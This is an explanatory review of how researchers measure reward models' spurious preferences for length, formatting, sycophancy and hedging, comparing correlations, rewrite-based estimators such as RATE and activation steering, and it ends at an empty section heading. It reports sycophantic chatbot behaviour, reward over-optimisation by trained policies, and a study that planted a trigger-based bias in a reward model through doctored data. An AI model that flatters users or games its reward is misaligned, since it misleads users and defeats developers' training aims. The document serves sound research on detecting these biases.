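# Measuring how reward models respond to length, sycophancy, formatting and hedging: activation steering compared with text edits

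## Reward models, concept directions and spurious preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that estimates how much a person would like the response. Language model developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model to predict those choices, then train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

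A reward model's score is an estimate of quality, and it can depend on the wrong attributes of a response. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) as attributes that reward models may favour. A policy trained on such a score can learn to produce these attributes instead of quality. Researchers therefore try to measure how strongly a reward model responds to each attribute, either by rewriting responses and scoring them again or by changing the model's activations while it runs.

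### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt x and two responses, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The judge may be a person or another language model. The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score r and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two scores:

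P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

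The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and any measure of a reward model's preferences has to compare scores. The size of a difference also means little across models. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) ran 200 pairs of responses that test helpfulness through two open reward models. The average gap between the better and the worse response was 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. A length effect of 0.1 points would be trivial in Skywork but larger than the average helpfulness gap in ArmoRM.

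Reward model training lowers the loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. If annotators pick the longer answer in most pairs, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length will fit the data better. Lambert describes sycophancy, verbosity and formatting habits as common biases in preference data. He writes that verbosity and formatting are easier to detect and reduce, while sycophancy often reflects human tendencies that the labelling instructions do not cover.

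To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small linear head that outputs one number:

r = w·h + b

h is the list of numbers that the network holds at the last token after its final layer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the last token is usually a marker for the end of the text. The head multiplies each number in h by a weight in w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at every earlier token. The earlier text can therefore affect the score only through h. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) follows this design, with a linear predictor on top of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and was trained for one pass through its preference data.

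Some developers instead prompt a language model to compare two responses and write a verdict. Such a judge has no separate reward head. The word "grader" covers both reward models and these judges.

### From the score to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N gives a better chance of finding a strong response, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, warns that it also makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors. If longer answers tend to get higher scores, for example, a batch of 64 will probably contain a few unusually long ones that could be selected for their length.

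Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Two such algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), recur throughout the literature. With nothing to hold it back, this loop can drift toward text that scores well and reads badly, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

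training reward = r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from it. One estimates it by sampling text from the current policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference. The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence is penalized. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used β = 0.05 in their PPO experiments, so one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for up to 20 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) of divergence. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

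The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the score. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which Lambert and others call over-optimisation.

### Activations and directions

Reward models and policies are both transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer represents each token as a long vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The Skywork model that Nadaf examined has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector, one from an attention step that brings in information from other tokens and one from a small feed-forward network. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at any point are activations. Since the final activation is a sum of updates, the score splits into one contribution per update. Nadaf's library relies on this split and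 treats w as the natural axis for reading a reward model.

A direction, which combines many of the vector's numbers in fixed proportions, often has a clear meaning, though a single number rarely does. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features correspond approximately to directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. Work on reward models needs only the weak form, and only for the feature under study. There is good evidence that models use at least some of these directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews an experiment in which a language model became much worse at predicting text after linear information about parts of speech was erased from it.

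*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes using a concept direction both to measure how much of a concept is present in an activation and to change the model's behaviour by altering the activation along that direction.

For example, suppose a reward model's final activation has only two numbers. The first tracks correctness and the second tracks length, with w = (2, 0.5) and b = 0.

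| Response | Activation h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Long and correct | (1, 2) | 3.0 |
| Short and wrong | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Very long and wrong | (0, 5) | 2.5 |

The very long wrong answer scores higher than the short correct one, and steering shows that length is the cause. Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activation, and this multiple is called the dose. Each unit of the length direction (0, 1) raises the score by 0.5, and this change per unit is the dose-response slope. Removing the length component altogether, which is called null-space projection, lowers the very long wrong answer's score from 2.5 to 0 and leaves the short correct answer's score at 2.

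Suppose a researcher estimates the length direction from a dataset in which long answers are also more often correct. The estimate will tilt toward correctness, perhaps to (0.6, 0.8). The slope along it is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, more than three times the true figure, and three quarters of it comes from correctness. Karlekar and colleagues warn that a direction may pick up features that merely correlate with the concept in the training data. A model may also, they add, encode one concept differently in different contexts, in which case no single direction captures it fully. Rewriting the text has a similar weakness. A language model that lengthens the short correct answer may also add a useful step, moving the activation to (1.5, 2). The score then rises by 2 points, only 1 of which comes from length.

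When a researcher steers a real reward model at an early layer, the later layers transform the change before it reaches the head, so the researcher has to run the model to find the slope. Simple arithmetic on the vectors can mislead. Nadaf compared each component's contribution to the score with the effect of swapping that component's activation for another, and found that the contribution did not predict the effect.

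### When a preference is spurious

A preference is spurious when a feature changes the score without changing the quality of the response. This definition is hard to apply to length, formatting, sycophancy and hedging because all four are related to quality.

Length is the number of words or tokens in a response. A longer answer may include a necessary step or warning that a shorter one omits, and a reward model should give credit for that. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that length make no difference when correctness stays the same. Its test uses three answers to each grade-school mathematics problem: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.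 The test can also detect a bias against long answers, and several recent reward models do penalise verbosity.

Formatting means layout features such as headings, bullet points, bold type and tables. The natural test is to compare the same content in two layouts. But a preference for one layout can be justified, because a table can make a comparison of six products much easier to read, and some prompts ask for a list. A preference for bullet points is most clearly spurious when they break up a single line of argument.

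Sycophancy can't be measured from the response text alone, because agreeing with the user is a fault only if the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore add a suggested answer to the user's message and separate two cases, using terms from earlier work. The reward model should favour agreement when the suggestion is correct (progressive sycophancy) but not when it is wrong (regressive sycophancy). They keep only the questions on which the reward model ranks the right answer first without a suggestion, since deferring to the user could be reasonable when the model has no better answer. This narrow definition of sycophancy leaves out flattery and emotional validation, which matter in practice. Lambert recalls an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025, after which the model told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

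Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty about an answer, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". It is appropriate when the answer is doubtful and unhelpful when the answer is plainly right. Fein and colleagues turn this into a ranking for any reward model that is capable at the task. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, it reads:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

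A reward model should score a correct answer slightly lower when it hedges, and an incorrect answer higher. A uniform penalty or bonus for hedging is therefore spurious, though either is plausible. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour directness even in wrong answers, whereas Lambert lists hedging among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

The average treatment effect of a feature is the mean change in score from adding the feature and changing nothing else. This average can hide opposite effects on different answers. Suppose a reward model adds a point for hedging on wrong answers and subtracts a point for hedging on right ones. If half the answers are wrong, the average effect is zero, the same as for a reward model that ignores hedging. Distinguishing the two models requires measuring the effect separately for right and wrong answers.

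### Predicting what a policy will learn

To measure a grader's preference for a feature, an auditor can correlate the grader's scores with the feature across existing responses, edit the text and compare scores, or steer the activations and record the slope. Each method describes the grader on a fixed set of prompts and responses, the audit distribution. Developers care more about the policy that training produces, which generates its own responses and may end up far from that set. Which of these measurements best predicts what the policy will learn?

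How well benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness seems to depend on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between benchmark accuracy and the results of best-of-16 selection on tasks such as mathematics and coding. When they trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, accuracy was only a rough guide to the policy's performance, mainly among the weakest reward models. Some high-scoring reward models improved the policy little because they started from a different model than the policy did. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were a poor match for a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model.

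Spurious preferences can also be weaker in the trained policy than in the reward model. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) used doctored training data to make a reward model favour a particular kind of response whenever a trigger document was present. The reward model's measured bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. The trained policies shifted by about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17 to 23% of the original bias, which the paper describes as consistent with a KL penalty. An audit of the reward model could still show which preferences the policy would learn most strongly if they all shrank by the same proportion. If the proportion varies between features, even a perfect measurement of the reward model could rank them in the wrong order.

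## Correlations between reward and surface features

The easiest way to look for a spurious preference is to correlate a reward model's scores with a feature of existing responses, such as their word count. The same method works on the human choices that a reward model learns from. Two studies from 2023 shaped this research. One compared reward with length, and the other related human choices to 23 features at once, including agreement with the user. Both are now of historical interest because the models they examined are several generations old. Later studies have found weaker length correlations, mapped preferences across many more datasets, and shown how much a correlation can differ from a causal effect.

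### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a model was prompted for better and worse replies. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated length with reward within each set.

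| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response won | Reward model accuracy | Mean correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, most strongly on WebGPT, where the data favoured length least. Singhal and colleagues found that on most training pairs the reward model learned almost no difference between the two responses. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, and it also scored higher in nearly all the pairs that the model got confidently wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few features that these models could learn easily.

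The team balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference. This lowered the correlation between reward and length on two of the three datasets, to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but accuracy also fell, to 52.6% and 61.9%. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so an imbalance in whether longer or shorter responses win can't fully explain it. Policies trained on the original reward models also wrote longer responses.

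Reward correlates less strongly with response length in more recent reward models. Fein and colleagues scored the responses in the RewardBench 2 benchmark with five reward models. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for an older model built on DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for four newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid a length preference.

These figures are hard to interpret because they pool the responses to all prompts. Some prompts may get both longer answers and higher scores, which alone would produce a correlation, but a bonus shared by every response to a prompt doesn't affect which response wins. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation across the five reward models averaged 0.32 in absolute value when Fein and colleagues pooled the prompts, and 0.10 when they compared 64 responses to the same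 prompt. The within-prompt values ranged from −0.06 to 0.17.

Singhal and colleagues also measured correlations within prompts, so their values of 0.55 to 0.72 are the ones to compare with these much smaller values. Better training data probably explains some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the older DeBERTa model reached only 0.17 on AlpacaEval and 0.30 on grade-school mathematics. The studies also used different prompts and different models to write the responses.

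Length correlations also appear in graders that check a response against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 4,000 responses, from 500 prompts at eight stages of a policy's training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with whether responses met the criteria that require something to be absent. A grader with no preference for length could produce this pattern, since a longer answer has more room for the required items. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, so anything else that changed in that period would also correlate with length. The paper does not claim that length causes the higher scores.

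### Features of the responses that people choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked which features predict human choices. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. Each comparison became a number φ: +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if B did, and 0 if neither did. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

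P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Unlike a simple correlation, each coefficient α estimates how much one feature shifts the choice when the other 22 are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, against about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness was one of the other 22 features, so agreement did not predict choices simply because the users were right, at least as far as GPT-4 could judge.

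The 23 features were the researchers' guesses about what might matter. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead extracted features from the data. They represented each response as a vector that captures its meaning, took the difference between the vectors in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each vector using a few features from a larger set, here about 4 of 32. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how the feature affected which response was chosen, controlling for length.

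Across seven datasets, the same kind of feature could raise or lower a response's win rate. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 percentage points in LMArena, where members of the public vote between chatbot answers. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points in Anthropic's data, and giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points on Reddit. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lowered the win rate by 8 points. A developer who combines several datasets may therefore train a reward model on conflicting evidence about hedging.

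The result from Anthropic's data is weaker evidence about hedging than it looks, since the feature covers both an honest "I'm not sure" and a refusal to engage. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because their vectors were unlikely to capture correctness. Their figures therefore can't show whether people penalise hedging more on right answers than on wrong ones.

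Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted features in 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork preference collection, which developers had used to train several open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates into points of reward. A model with no other information about the responses would fit the rates best with a bonus of 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon. A real reward model processes the whole text, so it could learn a smaller bonus if structured answers also tend to have better content. It could also learn a larger one, as seems to have happened with length in 2023. Bharadwaj and colleagues use edited responses to argue that reward models exaggerate such imbalances.

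### Resemblance to a particular language model

Some features are hard to name. Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and a reward model might favour the habits of one model over another's. To test for this, Fein and colleagues measured how predictable a response y to a prompt x is to a language model m:

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. A cliché is predictable to every language model, so the next step subtracts what the models have in common:

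Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s over the other models in the panel

The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the 4,800 responses answered 2,400 prompts from real chatbot conversations. If a response scores −0.50 under one Qwen model and the median score under the others is −0.55, Δs is +0.05, and the text resembles that model's writing more than the panel's. The last step is to compute the rank correlation between Δs and the reward.

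The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16% of the variation. Four of the ten show the range:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
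| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5 7B, including the two built on Llama. Bias towards a reward model's own base model does not explain this, since the scores of the two built on Qwen3 barely correlated with similarity to their own base models (0.06 and −0.05). Fein and colleagues suspect the cause is the preference data, much of which comes from these model families. But they did not control for response quality. If good answers look more like Qwen2.5 and less like the older Llama 2, some of the correlation reflects quality.

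### Why a correlation is not an effect

The same doubt applies to every result so far. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, describe the obvious way to estimate a reward model's response to a feature, which they call the naive estimator:

naive estimate = mean reward of responses with the feature − mean reward of responses without it

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to any correct answer and 0 to any wrong one, whatever the length. An auditor tests it on 100 long answers, 80 of them correct, and 100 short answers, 40 of them correct.

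| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 points each) | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong (0 points each) | 20 | 60 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The naive estimate of the length effect is 0.8 points, and the correlation between reward and length is 0.41, well within the range that Fein and colleagues found for newer models on RewardBench 2. The true effect is zero. The estimate comes entirely from accuracy:

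naive estimate = effect of length + value of correctness × difference in accuracy = 0 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8

Statisticians call this confounding. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. The naive estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the reward model subtracted half a point from every long answer, long answers would still score 0.3 points higher on average. Something similar may be true of the newer reward models, whose scores rise with length on RewardBench 2 even though several of them give lower scores to padded answers to mathematics problems. Alternatively, length may affect their scores differently in mathematics.

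Reber and colleagues deliberately created a misleading correlation by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, but the naive estimate showed an effect, which grew as they added more typos. On widely used reward models, the naive estimates for length were much larger than those from their own method, which scores rewritten responses. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

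Comparing responses that match on the confounding variables removes the confounding, if the auditor has recorded those variables. In the example above, long and short answers earn the same reward once correct and wrong answers are separated. But open-ended responses rarely come with a reliable measure of quality, and the features are also correlated with each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A reward model that favored length and was unaffected by sycophancy would therefore appear to penalize sycophancy on these responses.

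A regression that includes both features can separate them, as Sharma and colleagues did with 23 features. The coefficients still depend on the audit data, so the same reward model can get a different coefficient for length on another set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues treat the coefficients as a joint product of the reward model, the chosen features and the test data.

A confounded correlation can still predict what a policy will do. Suppose a policy writes answers in the proportions of the table above, and a developer applies best-of-N sampling with the reward model that ignores length, breaking ties at random. The share of long answers rises from 50% to 60% with two samples and approaches 67% as N grows, because correct answers are more often long than short. The developer could predict this increase from the correlation, but not from the true effect of length, which is zero.

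## How counterfactual text edits measure reward sensitivity

An auditor can avoid confounding by comparing each response with an edited version of itself. If the edit changes one feature and nothing else, any difference between the two scores comes from that feature. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Label each response in the audit set 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it does not.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response so that the label flips and everything else stays the same.
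3. Score both versions with the reward model.
4. Subtract the score without the feature from the score with it, and average the differences.

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, telling it, for example, to make an answer longer but "change *nothing* else". Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. The instructions took some trial and error, since GPT-4o often answered a response that was phrased as a question instead of rewriting it, until they told it not to. The wording of the instruction also defines the feature being measured. Asking for a more helpful answer and asking for a more helpful answer with extra information produce different edits, so they estimate different effects.

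### The average treatment effect and its two parts

Write y(1) and y(0) for two versions of a response that differ only in the feature. With R for the reward and E for an average over the audit distribution, the average treatment effect is:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Only one of the two versions exists in the data, so the auditor has to construct the other. The same average over responses that originally have the feature is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Over responses that originally lack it, it is the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). If a share p of the responses has the feature, then:

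ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU

The ATT and ATU differ when the two groups contain different kinds of response. In the earlier example, the reward model adds a point for hedging on wrong answers and subtracts one on right answers. If 80% of the hedged answers in the audit set are wrong, compared with 20% of the unhedged ones, the ATT is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and the ATU is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With equal numbers in each group, the ATE is zero.

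The better average for predicting a policy depends on what the policy already does. If it seldom hedges, the relevant change is from unhedged to hedged answers, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) measures how that change affects reward. Reber and colleagues leave open how any of these effects carries over to a policy trained on the reward.

Text edits often work in only one direction: adding a behaviour raises the reward model's score but removing it doesn't lower the score, or the reverse. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. When GPT-4o proposed the behaviours for a reward model called FsfairX, adding them raised the score 45.6% of the time,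 removing them lowered it 43.5% of the time, and both edits worked 35.6% of the time. So about a third of the behaviours that worked in at least one direction worked in only one. The rewriter may cause some of this asymmetry, because if it also polishes the text, it will tend to raise the score whether it is adding a behaviour or removing one.

### What else a rewriter changes

Language models asked to change one feature of a text rarely change only that feature. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a misspelt film review start with a consonant instead of a vowel. It also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel.

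Edits for length also change other features of the text. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds new content by recommending at least 30 minutes a day. It also hedges by saying people "may" see benefits, and replaces plain words with phrases such as "muscular fortification". A higher score could come from any of these changes.

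One way to detect such changes is to reverse the rewrite. If the first rewrite changed only the feature, reversing it should restore the original scores. Reber and colleagues flipped the sentiment of responses from Anthropic's preference data, then flipped it back. The final scores had a visibly different distribution from the original ones.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that no text edit fully avoids the problem, because changing a feature means changing particular words, and there are many ways to do that. They studied language models answering questions, not reward models. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. They recommend comparing each edit with a control paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, and counting only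 the effect beyond the control's as evidence about the feature.

An auditor of reward models could use the same control, although random variation distorts an average score difference less than a rate of changed answers. Random rises and falls in score tend to cancel in an average, whereas every changed answer adds to the rate. The effects of systematic changes to the text, such as always correcting typos, do not cancel.

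### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), removes systematic changes by rewriting every response twice. The first rewrite flips the feature and the second flips it back. RATE then compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original's score. Let Re(y, w) stand for a rewrite of y that gives the feature the value w. The difference for each response is:

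- **If the original has the feature:** R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- **If the original lacks the feature:** R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first kind of difference estimates the ATT, and averaging the second estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of the ATT and ATU, weighted by group size.

Suppose a reward model gives 5 points for an answer's content, adds 1 point for a bulleted list and subtracts 2 points for typos. In the audit set, half the answers are lists with typos and half are prose without typos. The rewriter always corrects typos.

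| | List with typos | Clean prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 5 |
| Score after first rewrite | 5 (clean prose) | 6 (clean list) |
| Score after second rewrite | 6 (clean list) | 5 (clean prose) |
| Single-rewrite estimate of the list effect | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| Double-rewrite estimate of the list effect | 6 − 5 = +1 | 6 − 5 = +1 |

The single-rewrite estimates average zero, which would suggest that the reward model ignores lists. RATE correctly gives +1 because it compares clean lists with clean prose. A single rewrite would also have given the right average if typos had been equally common in both groups, because correcting them would have shifted the two estimates by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both the single rewrite and the naive comparison of group means give wrong estimates when the feature and the off-target changes are correlated in the audit data.

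The correction can be large. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, with ArmoRM's scores for each version. The single-rewrite estimate of the length effect is positive for all eight answers and averages 0.019 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is positive for five and averages 0.002. Eight answers are too few to establish how length affects ArmoRM's scores in general, but they show that much of an apparent effect can come from the rewriting.

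### The assumptions and the theorem

RATE's formal guarantee divides the attributes of a response into three parts: the target feature W, other attributes Z that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and attributes ξ that it might change (such as spelling). It then makes two assumptions:

1. **The errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Each rewrite draws new values of ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds the feature or removes it.
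2. **The errors add to the reward without interacting with anything else.** The reward is a sum of two terms, R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ).

For a response that originally has the feature, the expected difference between the two rewrites is then:

A(x, 1, Z) + E[B(x, ξ″)] − A(x, 0, Z) − E[B(x, ξ′)] = A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z)

Here ξ′ and ξ″ are the values after the first and second rewrites. They have the same distribution, so the two B terms cancel on average and leave the true effect of the feature. By the theorem, RATE's estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased if the reward is also bounded and the responses are independent samples that include both groups. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

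Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient and that the theorem shows only that imperfect rewrites can work in principle. RATE can also succeed when a condition fails. In another misspelt review, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence, so the spelling of the rewrite still depended on the original. The original scored 0.0520, the rewrite 0.0618 and the rewrite of the rewrite 0.0620. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −0.0098 for starting with a vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives +0.0002, because the remaining typos were in both and cancelled.

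### Tests against a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on features whose true effect they knew. They began with the experiment on typos in film reviews that begin with a vowel, using FsfairX to score the reviews. As they added typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates both became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

The second test treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should barely affect whether a review sounds positive. It used 11 versions of a dataset of about 9,000 film reviews. In the first version, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate rose sharply as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero,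 but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not.

A third test used helpfulness, a feature that should affect reward. The researchers estimated its effect on ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, while making helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate grew with that correlation, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, though RATE's varied less.

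These results are good evidence that RATE resists confounding, but weaker evidence that it gets the size of a real effect right. In both tests with a known answer, the true effect was roughly zero, so a method that shrank every effect toward zero would also have passed. The third test checked only that the estimate was stable. The typos were also an easy case for RATE, because correcting them has little to do with which letter a review starts with.

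### When the assumptions fail

Some edits are hard to reverse. In one HelpSteer example, the original response to a request for hit songs from the early 2000s gave five titles and some details about each. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o cut it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, it added a friendly opening but no songs. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate of helpfulness's effect on the reward is therefore 0.043, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.009. In another HelpSteer example, the second rewrite asked the user for more details instead of restoring a deleted summary, and it scored lower than the unhelpful version. Under RATE, that response would count as evidence that helpfulness lowers the reward.

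Length violates the first assumption in a different way, because lengthening and shortening a text take different skills. One ELI5 answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, was rewritten from about 70 words to 115 and then to 55. The longer version was padded and repetitive, and the final version was tighter than the original. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, in that order. The single-rewrite estimate of length's effect on the reward is +0.013 points, and the RATE estimate is −0.011. Neither estimate isolates length, because the original was less polished than the first rewrite, and the two rewrites differ in style as well as length.

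If lengthening adds a useful fact and shortening removes it again, RATE will count the value of that fact as part of the length effect. This may be unavoidable for short answers, which are hard to lengthen without adding content. Starting from wordy answers is safer. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models acting as judges, shortens reviews using a prompt to remove only redundancy and "keep every fact, number, name and claim". It also uses limits on length and word overlap, which vary with the type of edit, to decide which rewrites to accept. Removing only redundancy measures a preference for wordiness, which is closer to the spurious preference that auditors care about.

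The second assumption is a particular concern for hedging. RATE allows the effect of hedging to depend on whether the answer is correct, provided that the rewriter doesn't change whether it is correct. Suppose an auditor uses only wrong answers to test the reward model from the hedging example, so the true effect is +1. If the rewriter corrects every mistake on the first pass, both rewrites are correct, and RATE's estimate is −1. The auditor could catch this error by checking that rewrites of wrong answers are still wrong.

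Some features also make no sense for some responses. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result included the phrase "annoyingly the same size". The same problem arises with sycophancy when the user has expressed no opinion, so Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used double rewrites for their own tests, wrote 100 new prompts in which the user takes a position. They caution that synthetic edits may still miss much of the variety in how these features appear in ordinary writing.

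### Training reward models on imperfect rewrites

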